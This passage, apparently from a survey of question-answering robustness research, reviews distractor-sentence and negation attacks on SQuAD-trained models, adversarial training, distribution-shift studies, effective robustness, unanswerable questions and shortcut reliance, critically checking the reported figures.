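SQuAD2.0 training lowers the average slightly on the original passages but raises it by 3 points under attack, so the drop shrinks from 15.2 to 11.4 points. The SQuAD2.0 version scores higher under attack in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. HotpotQA is the only dataset where SQuAD2.0 training lowers the average under attack, and this is due to SpanBERT alone, which scores 32.3 with SQuAD2.0 training and 46.4 without it. Something may have gone wrong in that run, because the same model also scored 14 points lower on HotpotQA's original passages.

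These results make it unlikely that the models merely learned something about SQuAD's passages. But the models may have learned to resist only this kind of distractor, since the same program added the distractors to all five datasets.

### The negation attack

Tran and colleagues suspected that the false abstentions came from a shortcut. A model trained on SQuAD2.0 might find the sentence that most resembles the question and abstain if that sentence doesn't answer it, without using the rest of the passage.

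They designed a distractor to exploit this. The program puts "not" before the first adjective in the question, then turns the question into a statement with a fake answer. In their example, a passage describes keeping a discussion abstract enough to be independent of the choice of encoding. The question opens with the effort of maintaining a level of abstraction and asks "what choice is typically left independent?" The correct answer is "encoding". The added sentence repeats the question's opening and ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent."

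The answer is still "encoding", because the added sentence is only about what is *not* left independent. But a model that relied on that sentence alone would match nearly every word of the question, detect the contradiction and abstain. All three models in the table had been trained on SQuAD2.0 and could abstain.

| Model, as labelled | Original F1 | With negated sentence | Drop | Now a wrong span | Now abstains |
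|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 60.6 | 17.7% | 45.4% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 57.1 | 17.5% | 41.8% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 58.7 | 22.8% | 37.9% |

The drops are more than twice as large as with ordinary distractors, and false abstention accounts for 62% to 72% of the new errors.

The original scores differ from those in the earlier tables. RoBERTa scores 91.4 in one table and 84.8 in another because one test barred abstention, but that can't explain its 78.1 here, because the models could abstain in this test. Tran and colleagues give no reason. The most likely explanation is that the BERT and RoBERTa rows are swapped. In the ordinary distractor test, BERT scored 78.4 on the original passages and RoBERTa 84.8, almost exactly the reverse of the scores here. The share of questions that each model missed before the attack is reversed in the same way. The smaller differences,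 such as SpanBERT's 87.3 against 85.8, could arise because the program skips questions that have no adjective to negate. Neither problem affects the conclusion, since all three drops are about the same size.

The results fit the shortcut that Tran and colleagues proposed, but other explanations remain:

- **Overlap.** The ordinary distractor changes several words of the question, while the negated one keeps nearly all of them. It may attract the models more strongly for that reason alone. New wrong spans also became about twice as common, which suggests that the models often fell for the sentence without registering the "not".
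- **A habit specific to negation.** Since most of SQuAD2.0's negated questions are unanswerable, the models may have learned to abstain when a question and a similar sentence differ by a negation, even if they use the whole passage in other cases.
- **Confusing sentences.** Of 100 negated sentences, Tran and colleagues judged 43 fluent and meaningful, 49 meaningful but not fluent, and 8 meaningless. One claims that "The most not important type of Norman art" is preserved in frescos. Nobody measured how well people answer with such sentences in the passage.

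The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained on SQuAD1.1. If those dropped by 50 points as well, the main cause would be overlap, and training on unanswerable questions would only have turned wrong spans into abstentions. Forcing the SQuAD2.0 models to answer would also show whether the right span was still their next choice. The results do show that one sentence can override a passage that plainly contains the answer. Models may plausibly judge answerability from a single sentence, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

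### Training on the distractors themselves

A more direct defence is to put distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on SQuAD1.1 with machine-made distractors added, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. Then they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and changed the list of fake answers, so that a fake person was "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for ordinary BiDAF. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid some names from the training distractors.

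Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried more varied distractors, with random positions and fake answers drawn from SQuAD's whole training set. They used a stronger version of BiDAF with ELMo. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | At a random position | At the start, other fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
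| SQuAD1.1 | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD1.1 and AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD1.1 and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training on varied distractors reduced the drop in score under AddSent from 42 points to 6.5. By the logic of inoculation by fine-tuning, most of this brittleness came from distribution shift. Wang and Bansal point out that in SQuAD the sentence containing the answer usually resembles the question, so ordinary training rarely penalises a model for relying on that resemblance. However, the training and test distractors came from the same grammar rules, so the model may have learned to recognise their style.

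These results affect how to interpret *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (January 2026), a university course project. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh analysed the errors of ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, and then tried to fix them in ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million. When trained on SQuAD1.1 alone, ELECTRA-small scored 54.0% exact match on AddSent and ELECTRA-base scored 68.9%.

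The study linked 40.4% of the small model's errors to negation and 29.9% to the substitution of one name or date for another, with some errors in both groups. It concludes that the model ignores words such as "not". But it doesn't report how often negation occurs in the questions the model answered correctly, so the 40.4% can't show that negation causes errors. The study classed only 20.7% of the errors as distractor spans. Another 30.6% were partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", which are common even without an attack. Jia and Liang's 96.6% is not directly comparable, because they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack. The error count also seems inconsistent with the study's accuracy figure, since 2,089 errors among 3,560 items would mean 41.3% accuracy instead of 54.0%.

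The most successful fix trained ELECTRA-base on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% AddSent examples. It also used a contrastive loss, which penalises the model unless it scores the right answer above other names or dates of the same type in the passage:

L = −log [ exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σ exp(Sᵢ)) ]

S is the model's score for the right span, and each Sᵢ is its score for one of up to five wrong spans. The loss approaches zero as S rises further above every Sᵢ. Exact match on AddSent rose from 68.9% to 89.9%, 0.8 points below the score on ordinary SQuAD questions. The AddSent examples alone raised it to 88.4%, and the contrastive loss added the other 1.5 points.

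These scores are weak evidence of robustness. The model trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, about half of the 3,560 items, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe no separate test split. Jia and Liang's set covers only 1,000 questions, so many appear in several versions, and even a random split could put the same question and answer in both the training and test data. The ordinary SQuAD score may have the same problem. AddSent's questions come from the development set that supplied the ordinary test, and one training mixture includes 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the size of that development set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave tests on other adversarial datasets to future work. Moving the distractor to the start of the passage would be a simple first check, since Wang and Bansal's AddSent-trained model lost 28 points when the distractor was there.

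### Distractors for larger language models

Later attacks use whole passages as well as single sentences, and target language models that answer from a prompt. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) tested Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that highly distracting passages can make answers worse even when the prompt also contains a relevant document. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) added conflicting, adversarial and negated passages to answerable questions, and accuracy fell consistently. It proposes filtering out distracting passages before the model answers. Passages that contradict the right answer test something different from AddSent, because they may give a careful reader good reason to hesitate.

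*Adaptive Distraction* (2025) automates the search for distracting additions and uses a language model to check whether each one would change the correct answer. This is cheaper than using crowdworkers, as Jia and Liang did, but the check depends on the model's accuracy. If the distractor misleads that model too, valid tests may be thrown out and faulty ones kept.

A control experiment in *EXCISE* (2026) found that a distractor's content mattered far more than the length it added, which helps to rule out the explanation that any extra text confuses a model. The experiment used medical questions and two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters each. Each case already contained a distractor written for it, and the experiment added an unrelated sentence from another case. Blocking the unrelated sentence changed the model's answer on 10% to 14% of questions, compared with 8% to 10% for an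 ordinary sentence of the case and 31% to 42% for the case's own distractor.

### Cause and frequency

An attack experiment adds a sentence to the passage and changes nothing else, so it can establish that the sentence caused the drop in performance. Further controls are needed to find out which property of the sentence caused it, such as the unrelated sentence in *EXCISE* or the moved distractor in Jia and Liang's retraining test.

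How much accuracy a model would lose in ordinary use depends on how often such sentences occur, as well as on the size of the drop. If 2% of the passages in some application contained a sentence as misleading as Tran and colleagues' distractors, RoBERTa's 21-point drop would lower its overall score by about 0.4 points. If half of the passages did, its score would fall by more than 10 points. Neither Jia and Liang nor Tran and colleagues measured this frequency, and it probably varies a great deal. A Wikipedia paragraph seldom contains a sentence that copies a reader's question with one name changed, but a search system that picks passages for their resemblance to the question is more likely to return ones that are similar but wrong, such as last year's results for a question about this year's.

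## Comparisons across datasets and models

Researchers study more ordinary changes than added distractors by training a model on one dataset and testing it on others, without editing any questions. With many models, they can plot each one's score on its home dataset (the source of its training data) against its score elsewhere to check whether models that do better at home also do better elsewhere, and whether any model does better elsewhere than its home score predicts.

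### New questions in SQuAD's style

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, four researchers at Berkeley repeated the original SQuAD procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. To isolate the effect of the source text, they kept the same interface and instructions, adjusted pay for inflation and matched the passages to SQuAD's in length. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD1.1 leaderboard exactly as teams had submitted them.

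The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training questions. They scored 95.1 F1 on SQuAD1.1, above the leaderboard's human score of 91.2, so the leaderboard score understates how well careful readers who know the format can do.

The table shows the average drop in F1 relative to SQuAD1.1. The slope is how many points models gain on the new set for each point they gain on SQuAD1.1.

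| Source of the new questions | Questions | Models' loss | People's loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The new Wikipedia questions test a common worry about leaderboards. Teams submit repeatedly and keep whatever scores best, so their models may gradually come to fit accidental features of the test questions. This is called adaptive overfitting. The researchers split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts, where D and D′ are the sources of the two sets:

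L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of overfitting, the second is the effect of a change in source, and the third is chance in sampling the new questions, typically about 0.6 F1 in either direction. The loss on new Wikipedia articles was only 1.5 points. The change in source is small there, so a large loss would have pointed to overfitting. The models' scores on the new questions, plotted against their scores on the old ones, also lie almost exactly on a straight line, whereas overfitting should make the newest models gain only on the old questions.

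The slope of 0.92 means that the best models lose slightly more. A version of BiDAF lost 0.7 points, and XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, lost 2.7. Slightly harder or noisier new questions are a likelier explanation than overfitting to the leaderboard, because people also lost 2.7 points.

Models lost 14 points on the Reddit questions and 17 on the Amazon questions, while people lost 3, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of the models' loss. Removing malformed Amazon questions and answers by hand changed the models' average by only 0.09 points.

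They also tested whether the new sets contained more of the types of question that models already found hard. They reweighted each model's SQuAD scores on different types of answer to match the mix in each new set. For example, a model that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places would score 87.5 overall if the two types were equally common, but 82.5 if 70% of the answers were places. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Reweighting by sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Models therefore did worse on Reddit posts even when the questions were similar by these measures.

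The same models' SQuAD1.1 scores accounted for 73% of the variation in their scores with Jia and Liang's AddSent distractors added, compared with 89% or more on each of the four new test sets. SQuAD1.1 scores are therefore a better guide to a model's performance on Reddit than to its performance with distractors.

### Effective robustness

The loss in points can be a misleading measure of robustness. On the Amazon questions, BiDAF lost 21.0 points and BERT lost 11.9. But when Amazon scores are plotted against SQuAD scores, the slope is above 1, so models with higher SQuAD scores generally lose fewer points. BERT's smaller loss is partly what we would expect from its higher SQuAD score.

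Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing a model's score on new data with the score that its home result predicts:

effective robustness = S(new) − β(S(home))

Here β is the trend line fitted to a group of ordinary models. For example, XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD1.1 and 81.7 on Amazon, while a variant, XLNet-123, scored 94.9 and 85.7. With a slope of 1.36, XLNet's 0.2-point lead on SQuAD1.1 corresponds to a lead of about 0.3 points on Amazon. It was 4 points behind, so its effective robustness is about 4.3 points lower than XLNet-123's.

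In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD1.1 was the home dataset. The 15 others were the four Berkeley sets and 11 existing datasets, with sources ranging from news and film plots to school textbooks and medical articles. They fitted the trend line to fully fine-tuned models, so the effective robustness of those models is about zero on average. They plotted each score p as ln(p / (1 − p)), because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale.

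| What differed between models | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| Architecture (BERT-like, GPT-like or a combination) | No difference after fine-tuning to select spans |
| Size, among BERT and GPT-2 models | No strong relationship |
| Fine-tuning only a small share of the parameters | No noticeable difference |
| Two training methods designed to improve robustness | No noticeable gain |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples to write out the answer | Higher |
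| In-context learning (a few examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning) | Higher |
| Zero-shot use (no examples) | Higher |

The result on size is consistent with larger models doing better on new data. A model that scores higher on SQuAD usually scores higher on other datasets too, but only by about as much as the trend line predicts. The evidence on size comes from only two families of fine-tuned models, and the architectures that Awadalla and colleagues compared also differed in their pretraining text.

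Zero-shot and in-context models show more effective robustness than fine-tuned models, but they were not fine-tuned on SQuAD and so lack the advantage that fine-tuned models have there. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets. Someone who chose the in-context model for its effective robustness would get worse answers on SQuAD-like questions and no better answers elsewhere.

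Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned two GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the models' SQuAD scores rose but their effective robustness fell. They attribute this to overspecialisation. Results on individual datasets can differ from the average over all 15. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. On DROP, scores improved quickly only once models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits poorly.

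AdversarialQA is not among the 15 datasets. The closest is DROP, whose question writers also worked against BiDAF. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested ten SQuAD-trained models on a dataset they call AdversarialQA. They cite Jia and Liang's 2017 paper for it, but it is very probably Bartolo and colleagues' dataset, because all ten scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 3,000, the combined size of AdversarialQA's three validation sets. The table gives exact match scores for six of the models.

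| Model | SQuAD1.1 | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, large | 89.3 | 41.9 |
| ELECTRA, large | 89.3 | 37.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | 87.9 | 33.8 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 86.2 | 29.9 |
| T5, large | 86.1 | 37.9 |
| BERT, base | 81.0 | 20.7 |

The models score within about 8 points of each other on SQuAD1.1 but spread over 21 points on AdversarialQA. T5 and RoBERTa-Dist score about the same on SQuAD1.1, yet T5 is 8 points ahead on AdversarialQA. That looks like higher effective robustness, but T5 was not used to select the AdversarialQA questions, whereas a third of them are ones that a RoBERTa model failed, which may put models of the same type at a disadvantage.

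### Abstaining on other kinds of question

A model may learn to abstain on SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions without learning to recognise missing information in general. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) tested this in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* with short questions about where or when an event happened. They took most of the events from ACE, a news-related corpus, used single sentences as passages, and checked every question by hand.

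There were two kinds of unanswerable question. For a competitive question, the sentence contains a candidate answer of the right type. For example, "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" mentions a place but does not specify where she lost her seat. For a non-competitive question, the sentence contains no such candidate. An example is the question "When was the arrest?" paired with the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes."

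Sulem and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on SQuAD2.0. In two further runs, they first trained it on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One run used all three labels, and the other used only two, "contradiction" and "not contradiction". The table gives F1, which for unanswerable questions equals the share of them on which the model abstained.

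| Training | SQuAD2.0, development | New: answerable | New: competitive | New: non-competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 81.0 | 62.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD2.0 | 81.9 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD2.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The model trained only on SQuAD2.0 abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions but on only 28.5% of the non-competitive questions, which are easy for a person. A plausible reason is that only 16.1% of the unanswerable SQuAD2.0 questions in Yatskar's sample were unanswerable simply because information was missing, as all the new ones are. The MNLI results fit this explanation. The label for "neither" covers statements that a sentence leaves open, and the model learned much more about abstaining when that label was separate. Both MNLI runs used the same number of sentence pairs, so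 the amount of data can't explain the difference.

A model's SQuAD2.0 score can also be a poor guide to how well it abstains. The two MNLI-trained models differ by 0.7 points on SQuAD2.0 but by 28 points on the non-competitive questions, where the model with the lower SQuAD2.0 score does better.

These figures may exaggerate the failure somewhat, because a model that answers too readily would do better on these questions with a lower threshold for abstaining, and Sulem and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds. Abdumalikov and colleagues found better transfer with other misleading passages.

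*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* covers unanswerable questions from people who wanted to know the answer. It uses a different model for each dataset, so it measures how hard the questions are for models trained on similar questions, not how well SQuAD2.0 training transfers. The table gives the models' accuracy at deciding whether the text answers a question.

| Basis for the decision | SQuAD2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
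|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| One annotator compared with another | | 78.9% | 86.9% |

Giving the model the text adds 31 points on SQuAD2.0 but about 10 on Natural Questions and TyDi QA. Part of the reason is that the model has to search a whole article in those two datasets. Natural Questions averages 131 paragraphs per question, while SQuAD2.0 supplies one. The labels are also less certain, since the Natural Questions model matched them more often than two annotators matched each other. Question-only models beat the common-label baseline in the first row by 12 to 14 points on all three datasets, so their higher scores on Natural Questions and TyDi QA do not show that those questions contain more clues to the answer.

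Questions in Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0 lack answers for different reasons. Among 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, 38% were vague or ill-formed, and 25% were factual questions paired with an article that lacked the answer. Only 3% had a false premise, compared with 21.3% in Yatskar's SQuAD2.0 sample. The model made errors on 7% of the ill-formed questions and 24% of the factual ones. In one case, the model was asked who sang "Angel of My Life", was given an article about Billy Joel's song "My Life", and answered "Billy Joel". Training on SQuAD2.0 gives a model many examples of false premises, which are rare in Natural Questions, and fewer examples of articles about the wrong subject.

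Abstention can also help a system avoid mistakes on questions that do have answers. In selective question answering, a system declines to answer whenever its confidence is low. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right. If it skips 20, including 15 it would have got wrong, it answers 80 and gets 65 right, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. This works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong.

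According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Kamath, Jia and Liang observed in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) that judging when to answer is difficult, especially for questions from outside the training data. Sulem and colleagues add that the selective methods in that study did not identify unanswerable questions. A model may be confident precisely because it has found a plausible answer, so they conclude that training data need explicit examples of unanswerable questions.

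### Common sense across benchmarks

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, applied the same basic design to multiple-choice tests of common sense. They trained a RoBERTa system on one of five benchmarks and tested it on all five, changing the format where necessary but not the content. The benchmarks, which did not include CODAH, cover explanations of events (aNLI), what happens next (HellaSwag), everyday physics (PIQA), social situations (Social IQA) and general knowledge with some logic (CycIC).

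They measured performance loss as the share of home accuracy that disappears when the training data come from another benchmark:

loss = (A(home) − A(away)) / A(home)

This understates the loss on tests with few options, because guessing scores 50% when there are two. The last column below therefore divides by A(home) minus the guessing rate. Both loss columns average over the four other training sets.

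| Tested on | Options | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another | Loss | Loss of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 2 | 81.9% | 62.8–68.8% | 18% | 47% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 83.5% | 49.0–61.1% | 32% | 46% |
| PIQA | 2 | 75.6% | 62.8–70.2% | 10% | 30% |
| Social IQA | 3 | 76.9% | 49.3–53.1% | 33% | 59% |
| CycIC | 5 | 81.1% | 35.1–50.8% | 48% | 64% |

By the adjusted measure, the system loses between 30% and 64% of its gain over guessing when its training set changes. These losses are large even though nobody edited questions to fool it. However, HellaSwag and Social IQA already contain wrong options that their creators selected to mislead models.

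Kejriwal and Shen argue that a system with general common sense should not do much worse when the benchmark changes, and suspect that the system they tested had learned biases in each dataset. That is plausible, but the question format and the amount of training data also changed. A model trained on aNLI learns to choose between two explanations and must then choose among five answers on CycIC. The training sets range from 6,570 questions for CycIC to 169,654 for aNLI, and CycIC was the worst training set for each of the other four benchmarks. No experiment trained the system on a small sample of the new benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the loss this would recover. After training on SWAG, BERT gained 28 points on CODAH from further training in the same format.

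Versions of the system fine-tuned on different datasets made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. On 934 HellaSwag questions, the version trained on HellaSwag was right and the four others were all wrong. Those four chose the same wrong ending on 340 of these questions (36%), compared with about 4% if each had picked one of the three wrong endings at random. Their shared pretraining may bias them toward the same endings, whatever they were fine-tuned on. aNLI and PIQA questions have only two options, so models that fail on the same question always choose the same wrong answer. Their agreement there is therefore not evidence for the bias in the answer options that Kejriwal and Shen suggest.

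### Do new datasets expose shortcuts?

A model that relies on shortcuts can score well on a new dataset if that dataset rewards the same shortcuts, yet researchers often treat a good score as evidence that the model does not rely on them. For example, answers in SQuAD tend to appear near words from the question. If that is also true of another dataset, a model that picks the nearest suitable span will do well on both.

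Štefánik and colleagues tested the inference by ranking their ten models twice, once by accuracy on five other datasets and once by reliance on five known shortcuts. The shortcuts were choosing an answer close to the question's words, choosing the first name or date of the right type, relying on rare words shared by the question and the answer, expecting the answer to repeat any word from the question, and expecting answers of a certain length. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it solves and those it doesn't, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

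They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If C pairs of models come in the same order in both rankings and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall relationship. The last column shows RoBERTa's average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Drop after training on it |
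|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD1.1, validation | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Elsewhere in the paper, τ is 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA. With only ten models, the differences among the top four are too small to interpret. Testing on TriviaQA or AdversarialQA may therefore have revealed little more about these shortcuts than SQuAD's own validation questions. Rankings on Natural Questions and SearchQA had little or no relationship with shortcut reliance. T5 scored highest on Natural Questions, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.7% where shortcuts failed, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA.

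Models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, so the datasets share them. However, how much a dataset encourages these shortcuts doesn't predict whether it makes a good test. Training on TriviaQA made RoBERTa rely on shortcuts almost five times as much as training on SQuAD did, yet TriviaQA's ranking agreed best with the shortcut ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that some tests may instead measure how well models tolerate unusual formatting, such as the separators between search results in SearchQA. Training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance only slightly, and the resulting model still relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts examined.

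The shortcut measure has weaknesses. Questions that a shortcut doesn't solve may be harder for other reasons, such as an answer far from the relevant words. A very accurate model also has less room for a large drop, which could explain much of the agreement between shortcut reliance and ordinary SQuAD accuracy. Even so, a good transfer score is weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts. It would be more informative to split the new dataset's questions in the same way and report accuracy where each known shortcut fails.

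### Correlation and cause

Some of these designs support causal conclusions. The Berkeley researchers tested the same models on questions collected by the same procedure, so the change in text is the most likely cause of the lower scores on Reddit and Amazon. Awadalla and colleagues varied only the amount of SQuAD training, from 16 to 1,024 examples, so their experiment is good evidence that more of this training lowers effective robustness in those two models.

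Most comparisons between models are weaker, because the models differ in several ways at once. If a model had a better architecture but worse pretraining text, the two effects could cancel and the architecture would appear to make no difference. A plot comparing two datasets could also show the same straight trend line whether the models are all getting better at reading or all exploiting a shortcut that works on both.

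The plots also can't separate distribution shift from difficulty. None of the leaderboard models had trained on questions about Reddit posts or Amazon reviews, so training on a few hundred examples might recover most of their lost accuracy or hardly any of it. The Berkeley researchers also tested models that teams had trained on six datasets for a 2019 competition. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the trend line, but many of the others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone. The teams had used different methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra data. Isolating it would require training copies of one model on different data while keeping everything else the same.

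## Training experiments with adversarial data

Researchers who collect questions that models get wrong often hope to also train models on them. A shortcut such as picking the nearest date fails on questions written to defeat it, so a model trained on many of these questions should rely less on the shortcut. If so, the model should also do better on ordinary questions from new sources.

Comparing existing datasets can't isolate the effect of having a model in the loop, because the datasets also differ in their writers, passages and size. When Bartolo and colleagues compared AdversarialQA with SQuAD1.1, they matched the passages and the number of questions, but not the writers or the instructions. Isolating the effect requires assigning writers at random to work with or without the model.

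### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write without a model. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

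All writers earned a base rate of $0.75 per passage, or about $15 an hour. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so five such questions doubled their pay for a passage. As in AdversarialQA, an answer counted as wrong if its F1 was below 40%, but here writers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly. The two models, BERT and ELECTRA, had been trained on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions and were about equally strong, with F1 scores of 80.5 and 81.2 on similar questions. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

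Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets for each model, using only passages on which it had answered at least one of the five questions wrongly. The first set contains the questions it got wrong. For each passage, the second set contains the same number of questions drawn at random from all five, and the third contains the same number of ordinary questions. The three sets therefore cover the same passages and are the same size, with about 11,300 questions each for BERT and 14,600 for ELECTRA.

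They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set, and tested them on AdversarialQA's validation questions and 12 other datasets. The table covers the sets collected with BERT as the adversarial model and shows averages of the published exact match scores. All question answering results here use exact match unless stated otherwise.

| Model trained | Training questions | AdversarialQA | 12 other datasets |
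|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, random sample | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, random sample | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial, random sample | 24.0 | 34.5 |
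| ELECTRA | Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 20.6 | 29.5 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial data usually improves performance on other adversarial datasets and hurts it on a diverse collection of others. The averages support this, but the gains are much less uniform than the losses. RoBERTa gains about 9 points on AdversarialQA, whether it trains on a random sample of adversarial questions or on the questions that fooled BERT. BERT and ELECTRA gain only 2 to 3 points from the random sample and nothing from the questions that fooled BERT. On the 12 other datasets, all three models lose 1 to 3 points with the random sample and 6 to 10 points with the questions that fooled BERT.

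### Why successful questions taught less

Questions chosen because they fooled a model make worse training data than a random sample of the same writers' questions. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does.

Faulty questions could also explain the difference. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked questions were wrong. Many faulty questions could pass this check, and selecting the questions the model got wrong would raise their share, as in AdversarialQA. Writers fooled BERT with roughly 27% of their questions. If 5% of all questions were faulty and all of those fooled BERT, they would make up 5/27, or about 18%, of the fooling set but only 5% of the random sample. One published question from the fooling set is "What is Lothal and its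 ancient location?", which no single span answers well. Checking every question in both sets by hand and retraining on the sound ones would show how much of the difference remains.

### How the writers changed their questions

The writers working against BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people. The table shows how many of the 1,130 validation questions in each set began with a given word.

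| First word | Ordinary | Adversarial, random sample | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and names, and that writers stopped asking for them once they noticed this. The ELECTRA group also wrote fewer questions about dates. This may explain part of the drop in performance on other datasets, because many ordinary questions ask for names and dates, and a model trained on few such questions will probably get worse at answering them.

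In samples of 100 questions each, 7 ordinary questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random adversarial sample and 11 in the sample of questions that fooled BERT. The ELECTRA samples each had 8 to 10, so the difference for BERT could be due to chance. A few writers ignored the instructions and asked about the text itself, for example by asking for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". Such questions can fool a model without testing much comprehension.

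To reduce these distortions, Kaushik and colleagues propose having workers edit an existing question until the model fails. This would keep the mix of topics closer to that of ordinary questions. But the method may have a drawback, since editing existing questions produced some of the oddest questions in SQuAD2.0.

### Why the AdversarialQA results looked better

Bartolo and colleagues had reported better transfer to DROP and Natural Questions a year earlier. The choice of test sets explains much of the apparent conflict. The table shows how many points RoBERTa's score changed when adversarial questions replaced the same number of ordinary ones.

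| Study and training questions | DROP | Natural Questions | SQuAD1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, BiDAF set | +19.5 | +4.5 | −3.8 |
| Bartolo and colleagues, BERT set | +17.2 | +1.9 | −9.1 |
| Bartolo and colleagues, RoBERTa set | +16.2 | −0.3 | −12.4 |
| Kaushik and colleagues, fooled BERT | +9.7 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Kaushik and colleagues, random sample | +13.7 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

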